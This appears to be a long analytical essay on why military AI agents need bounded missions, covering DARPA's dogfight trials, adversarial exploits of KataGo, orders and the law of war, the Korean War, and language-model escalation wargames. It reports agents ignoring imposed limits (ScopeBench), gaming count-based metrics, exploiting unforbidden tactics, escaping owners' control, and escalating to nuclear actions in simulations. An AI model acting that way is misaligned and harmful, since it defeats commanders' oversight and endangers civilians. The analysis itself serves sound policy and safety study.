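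A known limit can also help the enemy. Suppose a third route, also worth 3, crosses a neutral country, and the commander forbids it. An enemy who knows this can leave that route undefended, and the agent still averages 0.75. An agent free to use all three routes would choose at random between the two worth 3 and average 1.5. Obeying the limit halves the gain in this example, which is a military reason to want fewer limits.

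Secrecy can recover some of the loss. If the enemy wrongly believes the agent may cross the neutral country, it will divide its defence between the two rich routes. An agent that always takes the permitted rich route will then get through half the time and average 1.5 without breaking any rule. This works until the enemy notices that no attacks come through the neutral country.

### What the dogfighting trials showed

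An agent may be skilled enough that the enemy gains little by predicting it. One such case arose in the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the Pentagon. Eight teams spent less than a year training AI agents to fly a simulated F-16 in close combat. In August 2020 the winning agent, from the small Maryland company Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger" 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

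Heron's agent had a recognizable style. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* calls it "hyper-aggressive" and reports that the agent scored 213 kills against other AI agents and died 16 times. Banger had watched those fights and tried to counter the style with evasive manoeuvres. He survived a little longer but never fired a shot. Verdict reports that, after four losses, he said the standard things fighter pilots do were not working.

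The agent won by flying straight at its opponent and shooting. According to GTRI, a Georgia Tech research institute which had entered its own agent, this is difficult and fighter pilots do not typically do it. US Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because the aircraft might collide. No pilot could die in the simulation, and the scoring gave the agent little reason to avoid a tactic that a human would consider reckless.

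The simulation left out much of real air combat. The aircraft had only guns, which Fortune (2020) compares to a laser beam, and the pilot flew wearing a virtual-reality headset. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, said the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers". The result is good evidence that a trained agent can find tactics its opponents don't expect, but weak evidence that those tactics would win a war in which most air-to-air kills come from missiles.

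DARPA next put AI agents in a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. The agents flew it in 12 tests against simulated adversaries in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The first dogfight against a human in a real F-16 followed in September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes how the team began with defensive manoeuvres before trying nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could disengage the AI at any time, but never had to during the dogfights.

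Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the engineers also wrote safety limits into the software, which they sometimes revised within a day. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the AI broke none of the training rules that protect airmen. Kohler describes the AI as "non-deterministic", meaning that it may respond differently to the same situation. The X-62A was therefore close to what a commander would want, because its own side knew its limits and an opponent could not look up its individual moves.

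The safety record is short, though. Kohler counts 21 test flights, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of those flights, so they did not all test the same system. If all 21 flights were dogfights and the AI needed a human to take over in one of every eight on average, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no takeovers. The official announcements also omit who won, so outsiders cannot tell how much the safety rules hurt the AI's performance in combat.

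### When the commander cannot list the options

A commander can approve two routes by name, but no one can list every turn a fighter might make, so the X-62A engineers had to state what the aircraft must not do and permit everything else. An agent that learns its own tactics will eventually find some that nobody thought to forbid. Pilots happened to have a rule already against Heron's head-on attack. When an agent has a wider choice of means, such as one working on computer networks, its commander has to worry about many more missing rules.

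The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has studied this problem for years. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, separates predictability from understandability. A predictable system does what people expect, and an understandable one does it for reasons people can follow. A system can have one quality without the other. If a drone always turned left near power lines and no engineer knew why, its crew could predict the turn but not when the behavior might stop. Holland Michel also asks how much of each quality a particular use requires, and *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI* (2020) lists standard measures for grading them among his recommendations.

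Such measures may be hard to devise. Summarizing the institute's findings in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) conclude that neither quality is fixed or universally measurable. Both depend on how well operators understand the system and on where they use it, so a good score on a test range may mean little in a crowded city. Autonomous systems can also affect one another in ways nobody planned, especially in swarms. Safeguards can add risks too, because backup systems make the whole system more complicated and may lead operators to check it less.

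Holland Michel puts the difficulty more strongly in a later report on data, calling the failures of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" (quoted by UNIDIR). If he is right, a list of permitted actions is only a partial guide to what an agent will do.

In 2021, Spazian and colleagues judged that systems performing every step of a mission alone were probably neither technically feasible nor militarily desirable. Their judgment about feasibility has held up poorly, at least in cyber operations. Their view that constrained autonomy could work for specific tasks under specific conditions has held up better, and the X-62A flights fit that description.

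An agent that keeps learning during a war is even harder to predict, because the version that officers tested is soon out of date. Freezing the agent, however, gives the enemy time to study a fixed opponent. Engineers could compromise by retraining it between missions and testing it again before it returns to combat. The one-day software revisions on the X-62A suggest they could do this quickly, although a day of testing will miss rare faults.

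### When only the enemy can predict it

An enemy may know an agent's weaknesses better than its owners do. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though ordinary amateurs could beat it. It exploited a flaw in how KataGo judged certain encircled groups of stones. A strong amateur who learned the method then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. Because KataGo had been released publicly, the researchers could practise against it as often as they liked. An army that builds its agents on a widely available model gives its enemies a similar opportunity.

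Fooling a sensor may need no computing. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a DARPA test in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect approaching people as US Marines walked around it. The Marines then tried to reach it unnoticed. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that enemies will exploit such weaknesses. They might corrupt a system's training data, feed it misleading inputs or jam its signals. It also says that systems fail unpredictably and without warning in conditions unlike their training, while still giving confident answers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) likewise expects AI weapons to misclassify targets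 in unfamiliar conditions.

Manipulation can undo the advantage of a mixed strategy. Suppose the agent in the two-route example checks its sensors before the draw and drops any route that looks blocked. An enemy who can fake a blockage on the poorer route will send the agent down the richer one, which the enemy is defending. The average gain falls from 0.75 to zero, and the commander will see only that the agent followed its orders and lost. Giving the agent wider permission would not help, because the enemy could then provoke it into more kinds of action, including attacks on its own side or on a neutral country.

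### A threat that leaves something to chance

A state might try to benefit from being unable to control its agents. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked how a country could make a credible threat to start a nuclear war that would also destroy it. His answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state makes disaster somewhat more likely for both sides, rather than threatening to choose it, and leaves the rival to decide whether to let the risk continue. Defence-in-Depth's *AI Arms and Influence* (2019) describes his example of two people roped together on a cliff-top, where one can frighten the other by dancing close to the edge, almost but not quite in control.

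Some simple arithmetic shows why this can work. Suppose a state gets 0 if it gives way in a crisis, gains $v$ if it holds firm and wins, and loses $L$ in a disaster. At a risk $r$ of disaster, holding firm can be worth it only if

$$(1-r)v - rL > 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r < \frac{v}{v+L}.$$

With $L = 90$, a state that values the prize at 10 will accept a risk of up to 10%, while a rival that values it at 5 will accept only about 5%. The more determined state can therefore win by raising the shared risk to, say, 7%.

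In most nuclear crises, though, a person would still choose whether to escalate, and the rival could bet that this person would stop in time. If the rival could see that an agent's owners were unable to restrain it, the rival could no longer make that bet. The laboratory incidents of 2026 make it easier to believe that owners could lose control of an agent. So in principle a state could gain from having such an agent.

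The rival gives way to escape the danger, so the danger has to end once it complies. An agent with an open-ended objective has no reason to stop then, and its owners have just shown that they cannot stop it. If the risk is 7% whether the rival resists or complies, the rival gains nothing by complying. It may prefer to destroy the data centres that run the agent, or to release an unrestrained agent of its own.

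The risk also has to fall between about 5% and 10%. Below that range the rival holds firm, and above it the threatening state would do better to give way itself. No one can measure the chance of losing control of an agent that precisely. The rival also can't easily tell a real loss of control from a bluff, so it may dismiss both.

Schelling's theory depends on a real risk that leaders will stumble into a war that none of them chose. A policy roundtable from RJISSF, the Robert Jervis International Security Studies Forum, discusses the historian Marc Trachtenberg's warning against building strategy on such abstractions. Attempts to look out of control have also disappointed the leaders who made them. In October 1969, President Nixon secretly raised the alert level of US nuclear forces, hoping Soviet leaders would fear that he might do something irrational over Vietnam, but they did not put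 the pressure on North Vietnam that he wanted.

Nuclear-armed states have so far been unwilling to take this kind of risk with machines. According to War on the Rocks, they agree that the danger of an accidental nuclear exchange outweighs any benefit from automating retaliation.

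## Orders, rules of engagement and the law of war

Armies have never been able to predict everything their subordinates will do, and they control them mainly through orders. An order passes through several levels of headquarters before a unit acts on it, and each level adds limits. If armed forces task AI agents the same way, the agents will normally receive bounded missions, provided the limits are kept when the orders are converted into instructions software can follow.

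### From headquarters to the unit

Suppose a brigade has to withdraw across a river while an enemy tank battalion approaches from the north. The division headquarters gives an agent 30 armed drones to delay the tanks.

In US practice, the order's mission statement specifies who will do what, when, where and why. Army manuals give the verbs fixed meanings, which often include a limit. For example, to "fix" an enemy force means to stop it from leaving a particular place for a particular period, so the task has a defined end.

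The commander adds the *commander's intent*, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation. Here the purpose is to get the brigade across the river. A subordinate who knows this can break off the fight if the brigade crosses early, without waiting for new orders.

Staff officers then draw boundaries on the map between neighbouring units, and a unit that wants to fire across one normally has to arrange it with its neighbour. They also mark out smaller zones with fire-control measures, such as a no-fire area around a refugee camp. The staff keeps a no-strike list of places that the law protects, such as hospitals. It also keeps a restricted-target list of lawful targets, such as a bridge that its own side will need next week, which units may attack only under certain conditions.

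Rules of engagement are usually stricter than the law, often for political reasons. They might require a general's approval for any strike likely to kill civilians. Legal advisers check plans and difficult targets, but the commander still decides and is responsible for the result. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to make such advisers available.

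### The order as a specification

For an agent, the division's order might look like this:

| Source of the limit | Instruction to the agent | What software can check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Fix the tank battalion north of the village from 04:00 to 16:00 | The time; whether any tank has passed the village | Whether holding it there still helps |
| Commander's intent | Get the brigade across the river; stop when its last vehicle is over | Whether the last vehicle has crossed | Whether an unplanned step serves the purpose |
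| Boundaries and fire-control measures | Stay between the railway and the river; no fire within 500 metres of the refugee camp | Positions of drones and targets | Whether the refugees have moved |
| Target lists | Never hit the hospital; hit the eastern bridge only with the division's permission | Coordinates; whether permission exists | Whether an unlisted building now shelters people |
| Rules of engagement | Attack only tanks and armoured vehicles; use at most 30 drones | Vehicle type; number of drones used | Whether a crew is surrendering |
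| Legal advice | Ask before any strike likely to harm civilians | Whether an approval exists | Whether the harm would be excessive |

Software can run the checks in the third column almost instantly, but their reliability depends on its sensors. If the enemy fakes the satellite signal, a drone may cross a boundary without failing any check.

The last column is harder. Let $C$ again be the set of plans that the order permits, and let $C'$ be the set that passes the software's checks. If the checks work, $C'$ contains all of $C$, plus some plans that only a person would reject, such as a strike beside a school where families took shelter after the staff wrote its lists. An agent looking for any adequate plan may happen to avoid these, but one trying to destroy as many tanks as possible will use them whenever they help. Missing limits therefore do more damage under an open-ended objective.

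*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent into clauses that a machine enforces once a legal officer has reviewed them. Some types of engagement would need separate approval from several officers, so that one compromised component could not authorize force. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Its clauses would fit well in the third column. They are meant to apply the commander's judgment to each engagement at the system's speed, but the commander would have formed that judgment before knowing the details of the engagement.

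### The case for mission command

In *mission command*, a commander gives subordinates a purpose and lets them choose the method. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its general philosophy of command. The US Army returned to it after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025), centralized control could not keep up with events in those wars.

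Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue for extending mission command to machines. Constant human control requires a constant radio link, which the enemy can attack, and it gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy useful. Armies already trust human subordinates to act alone within a commander's intent, so they could do the same with machines. Those machines could also divide up their tasks and delegate parts to other machines.

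Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to report back with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves when the news arrives. They treat the vehicle's behaviour as the disciplined initiative that a good human subordinate would show.

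The vehicle's choice is sensible, but the same behavior would be dangerous in an armed agent. If an agent gains freedom whenever it loses communications, an enemy can loosen the agent's limits by jamming its radio. A commander could guard against this by specifying which limits the agent may break to carry out the commander's intent and which it may never break. For example, the commander might allow it to arrive late but never to fire into a no-fire area.

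Mission command lets subordinates choose their methods within a limited aim. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, requires the commander's intent to be known and includes the desired end state in it. Human subordinates do sometimes stretch their missions. In May 1940 the German general Heinz Guderian, ordered to halt his tanks in France, offered to resign and then continued his advance under permission for a "reconnaissance in force". His risky advance succeeded, but his superiors had lost some control over how far the offensive would go.

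### A subordinate nobody can punish

Mission command also depends on mutual trust and shared understanding, which Jensen and Kwon list among its principles and trace to education and shared experience. Officers who have worked through the same map exercises and war games can understand a short order because they fill in what it leaves out the same way. In C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019), Jensen called mission command "a management of trust" and asked whether it was fundamentally irreconcilable with handing choices to algorithms. By 2025 he and Kwon thought a soldier could state an intent, with limits, to an autonomous swarm if the two shared enough reference points. They want the Army to record its exercises as data for this purpose.

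Robert Bunker, a security scholar, was more doubtful in a 2020 paper for the Association of the U.S. Army. He noted that machines have no morals and do not understand honour or self-sacrifice. He thought mutual trust could not apply to them at all, and that shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative could apply only in part. Hepworth and colleagues agree about mutual trust but upgrade the other four to "yes", because a commander can have confidence in a machine without the machine trusting anyone. They cite recent advances in AI, but they invented the mission they use to support the upgrade.

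Software also can't be punished as a lieutenant can. A lieutenant who exceeds an order risks a court martial, but software has no liberty or career to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the people who built, approved or launched it. The Forge's *Autonomous systems auftragstaktik and governance* asks whether people who will answer for the outcome can trust a system enough to delegate to it. Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023) suggests that commanders set out in advance what a system may do in various situations, much as patients leave instructions for their medical care. The system would have to fulfil the commander's intent, so that lawyers could connect its actions to a responsible person.

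Testing can partly make up for the lack of punishment. Engineers can run an agent through thousands of simulated missions and correct every copy at once, which no army can do with lieutenants. But a fault that the tests miss will also be in every copy.

### Objectives that shift with events

Some officers want agents to help set the aims too. In *Beyond Linear Planning*, Liikola and Blomvall (2025) argue from a Finnish perspective that fixed plans fail against an enemy who adapts, as they did in Iraq and Afghanistan. They want humans and AI agents to plan together continuously, treating objectives as "fluid constructs" instead of fixed endpoints. They hope this would surprise an enemy in ways that its existing ideas about war cannot explain.

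When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, soldiers took over the parliament without wearing the insignia that international law required, while Moscow denied involvement. The surprise worked partly because the insignia were missing. A planning agent trained on such successes might learn to treat legal limits as opportunities to surprise an opponent by breaking them.

Liikola and Blomvall also warn that too much AI autonomy could obscure who is accountable and weaken human judgment, and they expect agents to need authorization before adjusting tactics in combat. Their proposal still weakens the bounded mission, because an operation whose end state keeps changing has no clear stopping point. People also change objectives during wars, but a government can ask a general to justify the change. If the aim shifts a little with each planning cycle, nobody may notice that the operation has gone beyond its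 original purpose.

Two American officers, Rich Farnell and Kira Coffey, make a more modest proposal in the Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning*. They want agents to help rank the joint target list as conditions change, and then to draft the orders. This changes which target comes first, but a commander can keep the objective fixed. Like other advocates, they cite rivalry with China and consider it riskier for the United States not to be first.

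Hepworth and colleagues leave both the "what" and the "why" of a mission to the human commander, which in effect rejects shifting aims. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* raises the concern that technology may let political and strategic leaders bypass their staffs and undermine lower commanders. Those staffs and commanders add most of the limits to an order. A president who could task a swarm directly might send it a broad aim with no map lines, target lists or legal advice.

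### How the law limits an aim

The law of war restricts the purpose of an attack as well as how soldiers carry it out. The principle of military necessity permits only the force needed for a legitimate military purpose, and never force that the law otherwise forbids. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, states agreed that the only legitimate object in war was to weaken the enemy's military forces. Terrorizing a population is therefore an unlawful aim, even if it would help win the war.

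Under the principle of distinction, soldiers may attack only combatants and military objectives. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and its destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite advantage at the time. A civilian vehicle is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front and is protected again afterwards. An agent told to destroy anything that might ever help the enemy would therefore attack many objects that the law protects.

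The principle of precautions requires attackers to verify targets, minimize civilian harm, and do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. In the ICRC's view, instructions issued beforehand are not enough on their own. This counts against relying only on machine-enforced clauses, and it means there must be a working way to recall an agent.

Some missions remain open-ended even under these rules. An army may lawfully attack enemy tanks throughout a war, so "weaken the enemy as much as the law allows" has no fixed endpoint. The rules on attacks also apply only to acts of violence, so they do little to restrain an agent that steals data.

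### Why proportionality has no formula

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A programmer might try to write this as

$$H \le kA,$$

where $H$ is the expected harm, $A$ the advantage and $k$ a fixed rate of exchange. But states have never agreed on a value for $k$, or on a unit that would measure both civilian lives and military advantage. $H$ includes foreseeable indirect harm, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its power. $A$ changes with the battle. Destroying a radar may save an aircrew while aircraft are overhead and achieve very little once they are home, so the same expected harm can become excessive within an hour.

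States also disagree about how much to count as one attack. Several, including Britain, France and Germany, assess the military advantage from the attack as a whole. The ICRC replies that even then the whole must be "a finite event with defined limits". This is a strong legal argument for bounded missions, because if an agent's attack had no end, its owners could justify almost any strike by claiming that it contributed to final victory.

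Even with a perfect value of $k$, the formula would omit the duty of precaution. Suppose two plans offer the same advantage, but one would kill one civilian and the other four, and the limit on expected deaths is five. Both plans satisfy the formula, but the duty of precaution requires the first if it is feasible. An agent that maximizes $A$ within the limit would have no reason to prefer the first plan.

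Armed forces use numerical thresholds mainly to decide who must approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes expected to kill more than about 30 civilians. Strikes expected to kill fewer still had to meet the legal test.

### What the Red Cross wants

The ICRC points out that someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge every strike it might make, throughout its whole area and period of operation. This is possible only if strict limits keep the number of outcomes small. It therefore wants a treaty that, besides limiting duration, area and scale, would:

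- ban weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain, with machine-learning weapons and some swarms as likely examples;
- ban autonomous weapons that target people;
- restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships;
- allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- require weapons to destroy or disable themselves where no human can supervise them and switch them off.

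The drones in the example would fail at least one of these tests, because there is a refugee camp in their area. Many of the restrictions resemble current practice, since armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships, away from civilians. But the restrictions are proposals, and states disagree about how far existing law already requires them. The ICRC's paper also excludes software that only supports human decisions, so its limits would not cover an agent that plans a campaign but leaves people to fire the weapons.

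### When the rules loosen

Governments can rewrite rules of engagement whenever they like, and they often relax them when a war goes badly. In 1939 Britain forbade its bombers to attack targets where civilians were at risk. It allowed raids on German industry in May 1940, after Germany bombed Rotterdam, and in February 1942 it made the morale of German civilians the main target. The United States had entered the First World War largely because German submarines sank merchant ships without warning, but within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

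Long wars can also produce stricter rules. In Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal restricted air strikes on houses in 2009 because civilian deaths were turning Afghans against the coalition. In 2017 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis loosened the rules and dropped a requirement that enemy fighters be near friendly troops before aircraft could strike them. Commanders tighten the rules when civilian deaths hurt their campaign, so this restraint is weakest when a government thinks it is fighting for survival.

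In 2026, the ICRC noted a recent trend towards looser constraints on where armed forces may use autonomous weapons and what they may target with them. With AI agents, a government could loosen the rules for a whole force in minutes by changing a few settings, without having to retrain soldiers or persuade reluctant ones.

Strict rules also fail if the agent ignores them, as the models tested in ScopeBench often did. A commander can enforce some limits through controls outside the agent. The agent in the example cannot launch more than the 30 drones it has, and an autopilot that it cannot reprogram could keep each drone inside the boundary. These controls cannot determine whether a crew is surrendering or whether civilian harm would be excessive, so doubtful strikes would still have to wait for a person to decide.

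## Limited war and political control of military aims

How strictly a government limits its forces depends partly on what the war is worth to it. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who had fought in the Napoleonic Wars, worked out why in *On War* in the 1820s. His reasoning leads to an argument against giving open-ended objectives even to a perfectly reliable machine, because a state that wants something specific from a war can harm itself by winning too much.

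Clausewitz begins with war in the abstract, a duel in which each side tries to force the other to submit. Nothing in the duel itself sets a limit. If one side holds back, the other gains by using all its strength. Each side has to keep fighting until it has disarmed the other, because until then the other may disarm it. An agent told to maximize its side's advantage would suit such a war.

Real wars seldom go that far. They last for months or years and their results are rarely final, so each side has reason to keep something in reserve. Above all, a government fights for a political purpose, and the value of that purpose determines how much effort to make and for how long. Once the effort outweighs the value of the purpose, the government should make peace. Clausewitz adds that no sensible person starts a war without first asking what it is meant to achieve.

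### Stopping points that both sides can see

Nuclear weapons revived this idea in the 1950s, because a war taken to its extreme could now destroy both sides. In *Limited War* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Osgood argued that limits on a war's objectives are the decisive ones. According to the Army Heritage Center Foundation's *Limited War/Osgood*, he feared that if the United States could not fight limited wars, it would have to choose between total war, ineffective resistance and no resistance when faced with limited Communist aggression.

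Other writers of the period defined limited war less clearly. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, typical definitions only contrast it with "total" or "general" war, which have no agreed definitions either. Osgood's emphasis on the objective is more useful for AI agents, because "restore the border" is a limited aim whatever weapons the armies use.

Thomas Schelling asked how enemies who distrust each other, and may not be talking, could keep a war limited. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he describes asking people how they would meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Enemies can find a stopping point in the same way if it stands out to both of them. A river or a complete absence of poison gas stands out, but "only a little gas" does not, because nothing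 distinguishes one small amount from the next. Schelling called this tacit bargaining, in which each side shows by its conduct which limits it will keep as long as the other does.

An agent told to gain as much ground as possible has no reason to treat a river as a boundary rather than an obstacle. The commander may want the enemy to predict where the advance will end, even while hiding its route. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that an enemy gives way because of the damage still to come, so a state that destroys everything within reach has nothing left to threaten.

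### Advantage beyond the aim

A small model shows why maximum military advantage is usually the wrong target. Let $a$ be the advantage a state gains, such as ground taken or enemy forces destroyed. Suppose the government values each unit at 2 points until it achieves its aim at $a = 5$, and gains nothing politically after that. Suppose too that escalation costs $0.1a^2$ in casualties, lost allies and the danger of a wider war, so that each step costs more than the last. The net value of the war is then

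$$N(a) = \min(2a, 10) - 0.1a^2.$$

| Advantage | Political value | Cost of escalation | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 10 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 10 | 14.4 | −4.4 |

The government does best by stopping at 5. At 8 it is no better off than at 2, and beyond 10 it is worse off than if it had not fought. If escalation were four times as costly, it should stop at 2.5, halfway to its aim. As long as costs rise with escalation, the best stopping point is never above 5. An agent told to maximize $a$ would go past all of these points.

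Extra advantage can serve as insurance, up to a point. If the government needs 5 units and expects a counterattack to take back 2, it should aim for 7. This safety margin is finite, so the commander can include it in a bounded mission.

Engineers could also tell the agent to maximize $N$ instead of $a$. That objective has a best point, so it is not open-ended. But someone has to supply both curves, which is hard because the cost of escalation depends on what foreign leaders will do.

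### Korea, 1950–51

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. The UN Security Council asked member states to help repel the attack, and Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, said American forces were there only to restore South Korea to its position before the invasion. The old border, the 38th parallel, was a stopping point that everyone could recognize.

By late September that aim was within reach. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces, had landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean army, and the invasion was collapsing. This success made a larger aim look easy to achieve. On 27 September, Washington ordered MacArthur to destroy the North Korean forces and allowed him to cross the parallel to do it. He could operate in the North only if no major Chinese or Soviet forces had entered it and neither country had threatened to resist. He was never to cross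 the Chinese or Soviet border, and he was to use only Korean troops near those borders. But two days later, Defense Secretary George Marshall told him to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically" north of the parallel. On 7 October the UN General Assembly called for a unified Korea.

China's premier, Zhou Enlai, had already warned through the Indian ambassador that China would fight if American troops crossed the parallel. Many American officials thought he was bluffing. MacArthur told President Truman on 15 October that there was very little chance of Chinese intervention. Four days later, Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu, the river that forms most of the border. On 24 October MacArthur lifted the ban on non-Korean troops near the border. The Joint Chiefs of Staff questioned this but didn't stop him. In late November a huge Chinese offensive drove the UN army back, and by early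 January the army had lost Seoul.

After the UN army fought its way back to the parallel in the spring, Truman's government largely returned to its original aim. MacArthur wanted to extend the war to China. In March 1951 he spoiled a planned peace offer by publicly threatening to do so, and in April a congressman read out a letter in which MacArthur wrote that there was no substitute for victory. Truman dismissed him on 11 April. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate that MacArthur's plan would involve the country in "the wrong war, at the wrong place, at the wrong time". The armistice of July 1953 left Korea divided close to the original border.

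In the model, the harm from escalation rises smoothly, but in Korea it jumped when China entered the war. Suppose that unifying Korea was worth an extra 3 points and that a Chinese intervention would subtract 20. The advance was then worthwhile only if the chance of intervention was below 15%. Nobody in Washington could have measured that chance precisely, but Zhou's warning was a strong reason to think it was above 15%.

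Truman and his advisers enlarged the war's aim themselves, although the story is often told as one of a general who disobeyed his president. MacArthur did exceed the scope of his orders when he lifted the ban near the border. But those orders already led him towards the Yalu, because the remnants of the army he had to destroy were retreating there. An AI agent with the same orders would also have gone north, even with no ambition of its own.

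Some historians, including Chen Jian, argue that Mao had wider reasons to fight than protecting his border. If so, stopping just short of the Yalu might not have kept China out. Stopping at the parallel would have had a better chance, since that was the line Zhou had named. Both sides kept some tacit limits after China intervened. American aircraft did not bomb the Chinese bases in Manchuria, for example, and the Communist air forces largely left the UN's rear bases alone. These limits probably prevented a much larger war, but they did not end the fighting in Korea, which continued for two years after armistice talks began.

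### When survival is at stake

The model assumes that political value levels off early. In a war for survival, that value may keep rising until the enemy can no longer fight. Clausewitz expected stronger motives to bring real war closer to its abstract form, and the Second World War came very close. In January 1943 Franklin Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender, and over the next two years they burned dozens of German and Japanese cities.

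Even that aim had an end point. The Allies stopped fighting Germany when it surrendered in May 1945, and they let Japan keep its emperor. An agent with the mission "force the enemy to surrender" would also have a condition for stopping, though hardly any limits on what it did until then. A leader who wants to ensure that no enemy can ever threaten the country again has set an aim with no stopping condition.

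The two sides in a war may also have very different stakes in it. The United States fought a limited war in Vietnam to preserve a friendly government in the South, while Hanoi's leaders fought to unify their country and accepted losses that American planners had expected to break them. Osgood later acknowledged that Vietnam had severely challenged the strategy of limited war, although the strategy survived as doctrine. Limited aims therefore don't guarantee limited losses, because the enemy also decides when to stop.

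These cases narrow the argument against open-ended objectives but do not refute it, because most conflicts between major powers since 1945 have been over something less than survival. The danger is that officials will start describing ordinary rivalry as a struggle for survival, as some supporters of a national AGI project do, and then ask for agents with such objectives.

### From the leader's aim to the agent's

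Clausewitz and Osgood addressed their advice to the people who set a war's aim. That advice restrains an AI agent only if someone passes the aim on faithfully and the agent follows it. This is a principal-agent problem, in which the one who assigns a task and the one who carries it out may have different aims and information. A general can infer from the newspapers that the president wants a war to end, but an AI agent may have only its instructions, its training and the data its operators supply.

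The aim can also change as orders pass down the chain of command, because headquarters prefer aims they can count. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, although the political aim was a South Vietnamese government that could survive. Officers under pressure to produce results inflated the figures and sometimes counted dead civilians as fighters. An AI agent rewarded for the same number would have a strong incentive to do this too.

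Nobody has published a test of how AI agents treat political aims in a real war, but researchers have had language models play leaders in simulated crises. The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts, and *AI Arms and Influence* (Kenneth Payne, 2026) tested newer models in simulated nuclear crises.

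| | Rivera and colleagues | Lamparth and colleagues | Payne |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and a version of GPT-4 without safety training | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash |
| **Games** | 150, each lasting 14 turns | 80 for each set-up, each with two moves, plus 48 human teams | 21, each lasting up to 40 turns |
| **Objectives in the prompt** | The ambitions of eight fictional nations, some of which want more territory | Protect US service members, then limit damage to the fleet, then avoid escalation | Prevail in one of seven crises, such as a struggle over minerals or a threat to the regime |
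| **Measure of escalation** | Points for each action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike | How often players chose each of 21 actions | A ladder of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war |

In each game run by Rivera and colleagues, a single model played all eight nations. One nation wanted to increase its international influence, economic growth and territory, none of which has a natural end. None of the five models de-escalated significantly over the 14 turns. In the scenario that began without any attack, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. About 0.2% of its actions in that scenario were nuclear, compared with none for GPT-4 or Claude 2 and 7% for the GPT-4 version without safety training. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The researchers warned that different prompts could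 have made the agents escalate more or less.

### Asking for restraint

Lamparth and colleagues tested more directly whether a leader's priorities affect the actions chosen. They had 214 national security experts play out a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Language models played the same game separately, each simulating a whole team of advisers. GPT-3.5's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the humans' on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4's on 10 and GPT-4o's on 9. All the models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting.

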